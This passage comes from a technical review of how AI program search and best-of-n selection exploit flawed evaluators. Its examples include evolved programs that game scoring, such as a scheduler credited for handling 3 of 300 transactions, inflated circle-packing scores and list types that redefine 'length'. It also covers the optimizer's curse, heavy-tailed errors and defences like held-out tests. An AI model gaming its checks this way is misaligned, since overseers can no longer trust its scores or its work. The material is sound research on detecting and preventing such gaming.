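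The researchers then re-ran the leading programs and credited only those that scheduled every transaction. Evolution's largest advantage on this task fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02. Re-running didn't expose an exploit in another task, where the simulator calculated costs from network data that the program itself supplied and so reproduced the same false cost each time. Only a comparison with the real network revealed the error.

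An evolved program also used about six times as many tokens as an independent one, because its prompt included earlier programs. When both methods used the same number of tokens and the exploits were excluded, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on one geometry problem, its advantage was 23 to 28%. The results also depended on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, no winning program used the scheduling exploit, and evolution's average advantage on three tasks was 30%.

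Ishibashi and colleagues evolved programs that pack 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The best known sum is about 2.636, but some runs recorded scores above 10 billion. When a second agent checked each program for exploits, it flagged 7.8% of those written with GPT-5.2-Codex. The share rose to 16.6% when the agents could consult a database of earlier attempts, though each figure comes from only two runs. The checker flagged none of the programs written with the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini.

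The check removed flagged programs from the pool of parents but did not lead to better packings. With GPT-5.2-Codex and no database, the best valid total was 2.63599 with or without the check. The search without it ranked exploits above its best valid packing, but a simple rule rejecting impossible scores was enough to recover that packing afterwards. This works only if the system stores earlier programs and the false scores are obvious.

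A search may lose a legitimate plan if its evaluator doesn't check that plans follow the rules. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for better ways to choose what a language model drops from its working memory. The evaluator did not check that each program kept the permitted amount. In one run, a legitimate program led after 1,073 steps, but the search discarded it and kept an exploit that took the lead at step 1,264.

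### Mathematicians' experience with AlphaEvolve

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. The users supplied a scoring function that AlphaEvolve could not edit, but programs still got around it through the objects they returned. One user described a program that defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it.

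The researchers call exploits a frequent failure but don't give a rate. One mathematician reported that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Before each run, a separate agent checked the setup for known weaknesses. This caught many common exploits, but new ones still emerged during the search. Users therefore often launched short runs first, looked at pictures of the results, corrected the scoring and started again. Some added a second measure that counted rule violations.

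Their scoring functions also had to reward partial progress, because a search that receives only "pass" or "fail" gets little guidance. In one discussion, a user who wanted to cut all the edges of a geometric shape with as few planes as possible considered giving credit for cutting most of them, but pointed out that a 99% solution can be very different from a complete one. Partial credit can therefore lead the search towards plans that will never be complete.

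Limiting what the search can change may also reduce exploits. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a guide to using such systems in computer systems research, reports that exploits were much more frequent and subtler when models could rewrite whole files than when they could make only limited edits.

### Re-testing the finalists

Even without an exploit, a high score can be partly luck, and an adaptive search builds on whatever scored well. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, compared an optimising method, CMA-ES, with random search. CMA-ES moves its proposal distribution towards candidates that score well, while random search draws every candidate from the same distribution. Both were used to find settings of a bonus reward that would help a simulated agent learn to find keys and open doors. Each search tried 120 candidates, and each candidate was scored on three training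 runs per task across two tasks. Metoyer then re-tested the top three from each search on ten new runs per task.

| Search | Original scores | Scores on re-testing |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707, 0.692, 0.676 | 0.587, 0.596, 0.497 |
| Random | 0.610, 0.584, 0.510 | 0.632, 0.626, 0.619 |

In the new runs, all three CMA-ES finalists scored lower and all three random-search finalists scored higher, which reversed their order. Metoyer labels this comparison exploratory. Selecting the highest of many noisy scores could explain the lower scores but not the higher ones, and the new runs may have been easier or harder. Three finalists from one search of each kind are too few to rank the two methods. On a third task that neither search had used, the reward chosen from the CMA-ES finalists did better than the one from random search.

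### Accepting plans on unseen data

A designer can keep some tests out of the search and use them only to choose the final plan. If AIDE had used SpecBench's hidden tests to choose between its two C compilers, it would have returned the real one, which passed 43% of them, instead of the lookup table, which passed none. This works only if the search keeps a plan that really does the task until the end.

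Testing on unseen data can also show that a search has made no progress. In an experiment described in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent received feedback based on six models. Over 34 candidate methods, the error on those six fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model that the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

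With more data, the difference can be small. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent built at Meta that enters machine-learning competitions. The agent trained its models on 80% of the labelled data. The system used a hidden 10% to score candidates during the search and another hidden 10% to choose the final entry. After 72 hours, this system ranked at the 76th percentile of human competitors on average. A version in which agents measured and reported their own scores ranked at the 56th.

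Choosing the winner with the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it with the final 10%, so most of this improvement had another source. The researchers concluded that earlier systems had suffered mainly from inconsistent evaluation, including lucky data splits and bugs that produced perfect scores. They also concluded that keeping the evaluation fixed and outside the agent's control solved most of the problem, though they expect true overfitting may still appear with more computing power. Learning from earlier attempts clearly helped under this protocol, since a version in which agents started afresh each time reached only the 65th percentile.

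New data doesn't help when the scoring rule is wrong. The program that scheduled 3 of 300 transactions would probably have scored just as well on a new set of 300, because the scorer never checked how many transactions were scheduled. Metoyer's study shows a related limit. After choosing a reward on fresh runs, Metoyer gave the simulated agent a new action that reset its internal needs, which triggered the bonus. The agent's learning score on one task fell from 0.829 to 0.136. The search had never included that action, so neither the original scores nor the re-tests could have exposed the weakness.

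### How repeated use wears out a held-out test

Held-out tests lose their value if their results influence later attempts. Suppose a search now submits only exploits, each with an independent 10% chance of passing the held-out tests. If the system resumes searching after each rejection and may submit up to ten times, the chance that an exploit gets through rises from 10% to 65%. The risk grows faster if the rejections also help the search work out what the tests contain.

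*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of false improvements. Picking the best of several candidates favours lucky ones. Testing over many rounds creates more opportunities for a lucky result. Later candidates that build on earlier results from the same data can become fitted to that data. Standard statistical corrections deal with the first two causes, but they assume that the candidates were designed without using the test data.

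Their remedy reveals only which candidate, if any, the system accepted, and keeps the scores secret. The test data can then influence the search only through the sequence of past decisions. After t − 1 rounds with K candidates each and p acceptances, there are C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ possible sequences, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which rounds ended in an acceptance. The method divides a fixed allowance for error among all the comparisons these sequences could lead to, so it requires stronger evidence as the search goes on.

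For example, suppose each round tests eight candidates, the overall risk of any false acceptance is limited to 5%, and half of that allowance goes to this test. In round 1, a candidate that never does worse than the current system must do better on at least 11 test cases. In round 100, after three acceptances, it must do better on at least 53. Reliably detecting an improvement of the same size then takes about five times as many test cases as in round 1.

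Sun and colleagues tried this on a language model that spent 200 rounds improving a program for classifying forest types. They ran each method 30 times and used 50,000 separate examples to check whether each accepted change was a real improvement. With 2,000 test examples, accepting the best-scoring candidate led to 75 false acceptances, about 19% of the total. An evolutionary method had the highest share, at 20.7%, while the new method had no false acceptances.

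The false acceptances did little harm in this case. Accepting the best-scoring candidate improved the program by 7.04 percentage points, compared with 7.02 for the new method. A simpler correction, which divided the allowance evenly among all possible comparisons, also had no false acceptances, but it rejected so many real improvements that the program gained only 2.35 points. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from keeping the scores secret.

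*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) describes a simulation in which an attacker submitted 8,000 updates to a test with 200 data points and saw only the resulting scores. Exact scores revealed enough information for the attacker to overfit the test in all 20 runs. Rounding the scores prevented this in every run, as did scoring each update on a fresh subsample. The attack also failed with exact scores when the test had at least 3,200 data points.

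Such protection has a theoretical limit. According to *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026), methods that add randomness to their answers can safely answer about n² questions from n data points, even if each question depends on earlier answers. Without further assumptions, no method can answer many more. Ordinary searches often overfit less than this worst case allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) studies AI research agents that repeatedly query the same validation data, and examines why the gap between measured and true performance usually stays small.

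The safest procedure is to settle on a plan before collecting the data to test it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires this for every update, because its statistical guarantee doesn't cover unrestricted reuse of the same sample. A system that resumes its search after a rejection would need new test data for its next candidate.

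## How best-of-n selection favours overrated plans

Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring of n independent draws, so it favours plans whose scores are too high, even when the scores are right on average and none of the candidates is an exploit. Whether this makes the returned plan worse depends mostly on how often very large scoring errors occur.

### How much likelier a high-scoring plan becomes

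Let u be a plan's score quantile, the share of the proposal distribution that scores no higher than that plan. For now, assume that no two plans tie.

1. A single draw has a quantile of at most u with probability u.
2. The best of n draws has a quantile of at most u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ.
3. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile, n·u^(n−1). For a single draw this density is 1 everywhere, so n·u^(n−1) is also the amplification of a plan at quantile u.

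When an AI draws 100 plans and returns the one with the highest score, a plan at the very top is 100 times as likely to be returned as in a single draw, and one at the 99th percentile is 37 times as likely. Any plan outside the top 4.5% becomes less likely. These figures depend only on how the plans rank, so rescaling the scores without changing their order has no effect. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that with 64 draws, about half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores.

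Best-of-n can amplify a plan's chance of being returned to at most n times its chance of appearing in a single draw, so the cap rises with every extra draw. First-acceptable search has a fixed cap of 1/s, where s is the share of draws that pass the threshold. Suppose a model writes a certain exploit once in a million attempts, and the exploit gets the highest possible score. If one plan in ten passes the threshold, first-acceptable search returns the exploit at most once in 100,000 searches. Best-of-n returns it about once in 10,000 searches with 100 draws, about once in 100 with 10,000 draws, and about 63% of the time with a million draws.

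Best-of-n is a random acceptable choice with the threshold set at the runner-up's score, because once that score is known, the winner is a random draw from the plans that score higher. On average, a share 2/(n + 1) of the proposal distribution lies above that threshold, or about 2% with 100 draws. More draws make the threshold stricter, which is why the cap rises.

*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) uses the same formula, uⁿ, to model Simon's satisficing, with the number of draws as the limit on the searcher's effort. The searcher in that model knows each option's true value. Since an AI system has only a score for each plan, the same mathematics guarantees a higher score but not a better plan.

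### KL divergence

Researchers often summarise how far a selection rule moves away from the proposal distribution with a single number, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the rule returns plan x with probability P(x) and the model proposes it with probability Q(x), then

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the amplification, so KL is the average logarithm of amplification over the plans that the rule returns. For best-of-n with continuous scores, this is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u for the winner is −1/n, which gives

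KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, this is 3.6 for 100 draws. The largest possible value of log amplification is log 100, or 4.6.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact for language models, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better one, so KL never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact if the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice in n draws, as is usual for long programs.

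KL divergence grows slowly with n, which can make a large n look safer than it is. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 raises KL from 3.6 to 8.2 nats, but the limit on how much selection can multiply a plan's probability rises 100-fold.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a reward model's scores are unbiased, so that it overrates a given plan as often and as much as it underrates it. The winner's score will still be too high on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof:

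1. Compare the winner with the plan that is truly best.
2. The winner's score is at least as high as the best plan's score, and its true value is no higher than the best plan's true value.
3. The winner is therefore overrated by at least as much as the best plan is.
4. The best plan's score is right on average, so on average the winner's score is at least as high as its true value.

Smith and Winkler calculated how much the winner is overrated when all options have equal true value and the estimates have independent normal errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the winner is overrated by 0.56 on average with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten.

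The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, but not by as much as Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixed a simulation error in the results for three options with equally spaced true values. When neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the chosen option is overrated by 0.54 on average, rather than the 0.22 first reported. At two standard deviations, the best option has the highest estimate 92% of the time, and the average overrating is 0.21 rather than 0.05.

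Only the part of the scoring error that differs between plans affects which one is selected. If a reward model overrates every answer to a question by the same amount, the ranking stays the same.

Choosing by a threshold has a similar effect. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, describes a systematic tendency to overvalue any uncertain option chosen because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. First-acceptable search therefore also tends to return overrated plans if its acceptance test is a minimum score.

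Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate by combining it with prior knowledge, which usually moves high estimates back towards the average. If the correction keeps the plans in the same order, best-of-n returns the same plan with a more realistic score. The optimizer's curse alone can therefore mislead a user about how good the winner is without making it the wrong choice. Best-of-n chooses badly when a higher score no longer indicates higher true value, which can happen at the extremes.

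### Normal errors and rare huge errors

Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest-scoring of 100 plans has an average score of 2.51 × √2, or about 3.5. Because true value and error vary equally, each contributes half of that score on average. The chosen plan's true value therefore averages about 1.8, which is far above the average plan's but below the 2.5 expected if scores had no error.

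Drawing more plans still helps, because half of every increase in the score is an increase in true value. In general, this share is the variance of true value divided by the variance of the score. A noisier score makes the share smaller but never negative.

Now suppose the score has a rare flaw. For 999 plans in 1,000, the errors are normal, as before. The remaining plan has an average true value, but the flaw adds thousands to its score, so it outscores every ordinary plan.

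| Draws | Average score, normal errors only | Average true value, normal errors only | Average true value with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The flaw hardly matters with ten draws, but with 10,000 the search almost always finds a plan that triggers it, and the plan it selects is no better than a single random draw.

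The same thing happens without a separate flaw if errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. A plan can score above 10 because its true value and error both exceed 5, or because its error alone exceeds 10. If true value and error are both standard normal, the first case is about ten billion times more likely, so a very high score is evidence of high true value. But if true value is still normal and the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, the first case has a probability of about one in 440 million, while the second has a probability of one in 1,000. Nearly every plan that scores above 10 is then an ordinary plan with a huge error.

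### Theorems on light and heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved both cases in general in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose a plan's true value V and its error X are independent. The theorems are about the average of V among plans whose score, X + V, is at least t.

For heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues assume that the true value V has a finite average, that the error X meets a condition slightly stronger than having a heavy tail, and that very high true values are sufficiently rarer than very large errors. Under these assumptions, as the threshold t rises, the average true value of the plans above it approaches the average of all plans. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

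In the light-tailed case, the assumption is that as t increases, the chance of an error above t + 1 shrinks towards zero relative to the chance of one above t, as it does for normal errors. If true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the plans above the threshold then grows without limit as the threshold rises.

Kwa and colleagues note that their threshold could describe "a satisficing agent that takes random acceptable actions". Their result therefore applies to an agent that picks randomly among acceptable plans when a designer keeps raising the threshold. It also applies to best-of-n, because the runner-up's score acts as a threshold that rises with n.

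Gui and colleagues add an intermediate case, in which the chance of a large error falls by a constant factor for each extra point, as in the Laplace distribution. The winner's average true value then rises with n before levelling off. When true value is standard normal and the errors are Laplace with scale 1, it levels off at 1.

They also prove that drawing more plans never lowers the winner's average true value as long as, throughout the ranking, plans with higher scores are better on average than plans with lower ones, even if only slightly.

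Heavy tails also weaken the protection that a limit on KL divergence provides. Kwa and colleagues show that if the scores themselves are heavy-tailed, a distribution over plans can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the original model stays arbitrarily close to zero. Such a distribution returns an extreme plan very rarely, but that plan's score is high enough to raise the average. A model trained to raise its score under a KL penalty could in principle learn one of these distributions.

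Best-of-n can select an extreme plan only if it has drawn one. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), the winning plan's average score grows no faster than a power of log n for a broad class of distributions, which includes some heavy-tailed ones but not power laws such as 1/x³. This limits how inflated the winning score can get, but the winner's true value can still fall back to the average.

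### When errors depend on true value

The light-tail theorem assumes that errors are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues expect real reward models to violate this assumption. They describe a score whose errors are normally distributed for plans with a true value between −1 and 1, and zero for all other plans. These errors have light tails and average zero at every true value. But a large error can give a middling plan a higher score than an excellent one, so the highest scores go almost entirely to middling plans.

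Gui and colleagues generalise this to normal errors whose spread depends on true value. If true values are bounded, the winner's true value approaches the level where errors are most spread out as n grows. If that level is below average, best-of-n eventually does worse than a random draw. This happened in some of their simulations. In one simulation where quality fell, the score's overall ranking accuracy was still 0.83.

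Exploits could easily produce this pattern. Honest programs of similar quality may get similar scores, while worthless ones may score close to zero or close to the maximum, depending on whether they trigger a flaw in the scoring. Scoring errors would then vary most among the programs with the lowest true value.

### What researchers have measured

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts were approximately normal. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify.

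Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also used an optimisation method to search for text that Starling would overrate. The highest score it found was about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for ordinary text. The chat model had practically no chance of writing the text that scored 2.2.

These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't establish it, because Kwa and colleagues measured scores rather than errors. They suspect that other researchers had seen quality fall despite light tails because the errors weren't independent of true value.

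In 2026, Gui and colleagues compared reward model scores with the known correctness of responses. Their main data had 32 responses per prompt, written by four models, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and following instructions. Across 65 combinations of benchmark and reward model, failures at the top of the score range were rare and occurred only in code generation.

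Researchers deliberately caused a reward model to overrate wrong answers by withholding the problem. They had four reward models each score 256 answers to every problem in MATH-500, with or without the problem as input. The 1% of answers that one model, Tulu, scored highest were 5.4 percentage points more likely to be correct than the average answer when it was given the problem, but 3.1 points less likely when it was given only the answers. A reward model's highest scores can therefore be a good guide to correctness with one input format and a bad one with another.

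Tail shape can also vary between prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes a method for estimating it for each prompt from the reward model's scores alone. Like Kwa and colleagues' measurements, these estimates show how often high scores occur but not how many of them are errors.

### Correct plans against wrong ones

When every plan is either right or wrong, best-of-n returns a right one only if the highest-scoring correct plan outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses this case. Drawing two plans instead of one helps if a random correct plan outscores a random wrong one more than half of the time. With many draws, the outcome depends only on the upper tails of the two score distributions.

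If both groups' scores are normal, the group with the larger spread eventually wins, even if its average is lower. Let μc and σc be the average and standard deviation of the correct plans' scores, and μw and σw those of the wrong plans' scores. If correct plans score higher on average but wrong plans vary more, the best wrong plan catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

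Suppose correct plans score one point higher on average than wrong plans and have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong plans have a standard deviation of 1.5, the formula gives about 7 draws, but if it is 1.25, the formula gives about 3,000. So a small difference in spread, which a designer could easily misjudge, determines whether 100 draws is too many. The formula is only a rough guide, partly because it ignores how common correct plans are.

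The chance of failure can also fall slowly as n grows. With a perfect selector, it falls exponentially. Yano and colleagues find that with normally distributed scores, it falls only about as fast as an inverse power of n, even when the correct plans' scores have the larger spread.

A score that separates right from wrong answers well overall can still lead best-of-n selection to pick overrated ones. Across the 105,840 sampled answers analysed in *UniScale* (2026), correct answers averaged 0.88 and clustered near the maximum score of 1. A random correct answer outscored a random wrong one about 81% of the time. *UniScale* attributes the wrong answers' scores to random spread rather than systematic overrating, and concludes that the score is a reliable guide for selection. But random spread is enough to put some wrong answers near the top. With many draws, the reliability of selection depends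 on how many of the answers scoring close to 1 are wrong, which the 81% figure doesn't show.

### Precision at the top of the score range

Iyengar proves a general version of this for top-score selection. Let p be the chance that a draw is correct, and let g_c(y) and g_w(y) be the densities of correct and wrong plans' scores at score y. The share of plans with score y that are correct is

p·g_c(y) / (p·g_c(y) + (1 − p)·g_w(y)).

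The chance that a winner with score y is correct equals the precision at y, which is the share of plans with that score that are correct. As n grows, the winner's score moves towards the top of the range, so the chance that best-of-n returns a correct plan approaches the precision there. If many plans tie for the highest score, this is the share of those plans that are correct. For first-acceptable search and random choice among acceptable plans, the chance instead approaches the share of all passing plans that are correct.

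Precision at the top can be higher or lower than the average. Take the earlier examples of an easier task, where 88.5% of passing plans are correct, and a harder one, where 15% are. Suppose a few of the passing plans also get top marks. On the easier task, 0.1% of draws are correct plans with top marks and another 0.1% are exploits with top marks, so precision at the top is 50%. On the harder task, 0.2% of draws are correct plans with top marks and only 0.01% are exploits with top marks, so precision at the top is 95%. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, the chances of returning a correct plan are:

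| Draws | Easier task, first-acceptable | Easier task, best-of-n | Harder task, first-acceptable | Harder task, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86.2% | 85.8% | 7.0% | 7.4% |
| 100 | 88.5% | 81.7% | 15.3% | 28.1% |
| 1,000 | 88.5% | 55.2% | 15.4% | 85.1% |
| No limit | 88.5% | 50.0% | 15.4% | 95.2% |

With ten draws, the rules perform about equally well, because few searches find a plan with top marks. With 1,000 draws, best-of-n is far better on the harder task and far worse on the easier one. One could not have predicted this from the test's average quality, since the plans that pass it are much more reliable on the easier task.

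In Iyengar's measurements, too, taking the highest score did better on some benchmarks and worse on others. On MATH-500, the answer scored highest by Weaver, a method that combines several imperfect checkers, was right 86 to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers selected by language-model judges. On GPQA's science questions, Weaver's highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46 to 49% for answers selected with a single judge call. The methods used different checkers, so some of the gap may come from the checkers rather than the selection rules. On SWE-Bench Verified, Iyengar compared taking the highest score with applying a pass threshold to the same score. Taking the highest score beat every threshold tried when there were two or more patches to choose from.

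A designer can estimate precision at the top by labelling high-scoring plans as correct or wrong, but needs enough draws to include scores as high as those that will decide the final search. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect confined to the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until n approaches 1,000. In their simulations, errors with moderately heavy tails made quality decline visibly within 512 draws. For one distribution with a slightly heavy tail, quality was still rising at 512 draws, although in theory it must eventually fall. Their main data, with 32 responses per prompt, therefore can't rule out failures at larger n.

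Measuring the tails gives a more accurate forecast than assuming their shape. Iyengar's forecast for top-score selection on SWE-Bench Verified was about 5 percentage points too high with the observed tails and about 7 points too low with assumed normal tails.

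## What large n does to quality, and how to limit the damage

In experiments, as n grows, the plan that best-of-n returns often gets better at first and then worse, even though its score keeps rising. The decline tends to be worst with small reward models, and thousands of draws can still help when the reward model is good. Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent the decline, but most need either some plans whose true value is known or a setting that is hard to choose without such plans.

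### The first measurements

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues introduced GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained a verifier, a model that estimates whether a solution is correct, and returned the solution it ranked highest. Accuracy rose as the number of solutions generated per problem increased to several hundred, then fell as it increased further.

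Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the decline systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true value and trained other reward models on its preferences. This let them measure the quality of any number of answers without human judges. For best-of-n, they fitted the curve

gain in true value = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the proposal distribution, and α and β are constants. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so the decline is slow when measured in draws. If the gain peaks at 100 draws, half of it remains at about 100,000 draws, and it disappears at about five million. However, the gold model was itself only a reward model, so an answer that fooled it counted as a good one.

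### Why a small average error is not enough

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how a reward model that is accurate on ordinary plans can fail at large n. They measure its accuracy by ε, the root-mean-square error of its scores on plans from the proposal distribution. A short argument limits the damage:

1. Best-of-n makes no plan more than n times as likely as it is in a single draw.
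2. The average squared error among the returned plans is therefore at most nε².
3. The average size of the error is then at most ε√n.

If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the limit is 0.1 with 100 draws. With 10,000 draws it is 1, which is the whole scale.

Some problems come close to this limit. Suppose each draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a worthless exploit that scores 1, while every other plan gets an exactly correct score below 1. Then ε is 0.01, and best-of-n with 10,000 draws returns the exploit about 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently large n, some problems have losses close to ε√n. The theorem covers worst cases, so it doesn't imply that every reward model fails.

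More draws also make the search more likely to find a good plan. To account for this, Huang and colleagues compare best-of-n with some better rule. Their bound on the loss adds a second term, roughly C/n, where C is the average amplification that the better rule needs. If the better rule always returns a correct plan, C is 1/p, where p is the chance that a draw is correct, so harder tasks need more draws because p is smaller.

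The n that minimises the bound balances its two terms. If ε falls to an eighth, this n rises about fourfold and the loss falls to about a quarter, whereas the best possible rule could cut the loss to an eighth. When every plan is simply right or wrong, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to the best possible rule. But choosing that n requires knowing both ε and C.

### Weak and strong reward models

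Huang and colleagues also tested best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws, using four reward models. With OASST, the smallest at 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell while the average score kept rising. The table gives results at 8,192 draws for answers written by Mistral-7B, an older open model. Each figure is the change in accuracy relative to a single draw, so +100% means accuracy doubled.

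| Reward model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12% | −20% |
| GEMMA-RM | +22% | +47% |
| LLAMA-RM | +58% | +133% |
| ARMO-RM | +64% | +102% |

With the better reward models, accuracy sometimes kept rising up to the largest n. Huang and colleagues plotted the scores of correct and wrong answers separately for one GSM8K problem. ARMO-RM, the largest of the four models, gave its highest scores only to correct answers, so drawing more answers to that problem could only raise the chance of returning a correct one.

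Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found steeper declines with far fewer draws. They used OASST to choose among up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at 512 draws. On MATH-500 it fell from 11.5% to 8.5%, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 17.3% to 1.7%. Accuracy on GSM8K also fell at large n with two newer reward models of similar size, and both performed worse than OASST.

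A larger reward model doesn't always prevent a decline in quality either. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) reports one with Skywork-Reward-V2, which has eight billion parameters. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, fell within 48 draws while the reward score kept rising.

To find the cause, Yano and colleagues examined the scores of 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but with most of the six reward models, the wrong answers' scores varied more. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this means that as n grows, best-of-n improves at first but eventually picks wrong answers. In practice, accuracy kept improving in some settings and levelled off or fell in others.

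Best-of-n can also undermine a separate acceptance test. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) considers a system that first removes answers that fail a learned safety check, then returns the highest-scoring answer that remains. Suppose 1% of the answers that pass are unsafe, and these score highest because they are the most detailed. The highest-scoring of 100 passing answers would then be unsafe 63% of the time.

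### How often quality can change direction

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define reward hacking by a rule's average results. They consider rules with a setting, such as n, that raises both the average score and the KL divergence from the proposal distribution. Reward hacking occurs if, beyond some value of the setting, called the hacking threshold, average true value falls while the average score and KL divergence keep rising. By this definition, a search can return many exploits without reward hacking, as long as average true value is still rising.

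A simple example shows how too many draws can lower quality. Let u be a plan's score quantile, and let its true value be proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that the best plans have a value of 1. The best plans are at about the 92nd percentile of scores, while plans at the very top are worthless. A single draw has an average true value of 0.19. The average under best-of-n peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13 draws, then falls to 0.27 with 100 draws and 0.03 with 1,000.

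Average true value can have more than one turning point as n grows, so a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues is too general as stated. The theorem allows at most one, whatever the relation between score and true value. For example, let v(u) be the average true value of plans at quantile u, with v(u) = 1 + u − 2u¹⁰ + 3u¹⁰⁰, which meets the theorem's conditions. The average for best-of-n rises from 1.35 with one draw to 1.39 with two, falls to 1.12 with 19, and rises again to 1.67 with 100.

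A narrower version does hold. Integrating by parts gives the rate at which the average changes with n:

∫ v′(u) · (−log u) · uⁿ du, for u from 0 to 1.

Here v′(u) is the slope of true value at quantile u. The other factors are never negative, and as n grows they shift the weight towards higher scores. By a standard theorem about weights of this kind, the average true value can't change direction more often than v does. So if true value rises and then falls across the score ranking, as in the simple example, the average true value under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows.

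With at most one turning point, there are four cases:

- Monotonic improvement: true value rises with every extra draw.
- Reward hacking: it rises at first and then falls.
- Reward grokking: it falls at first and then rises.
- Immediate decline: it falls from the start.

Yano and colleagues derive the same four cases for tasks where every answer is either right or wrong. Reward grokking can happen when correct answers score lower on average than wrong ones but their scores vary more.

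Drawing a second plan helps if score rank and true value are positively correlated across all plans. At large n, the effect of further draws depends on whether true value rises or falls with score at the very top of the ranking. Khalaf and colleagues predict the initial direction from the slope at the lowest scores, but this is unreliable because n starts at 1, where plans from the whole ranking still matter.

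### Choosing n with labelled plans

HedgeTune, a method by Khalaf and colleagues, uses plans with known true value to find the best n:

1. Score the labelled plans and convert the scores to quantiles.
2. For a given n, weight each plan by nu^(n−1), so that it counts as much as it would under best-of-n.
3. Find the n at which the weighted average of true value stops changing.

The labels can come from people, or from a judge model that takes too much compute to run on every request. They only need to be collected once, and a smaller n then reduces the compute needed for every later search. In the simple example, the method finds the peak at 12 or 13 draws. Khalaf and colleagues also tried it on small reward models they had trained on a gold model's preferences, with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where reward hacking occurred, they could find the n with the highest true value.

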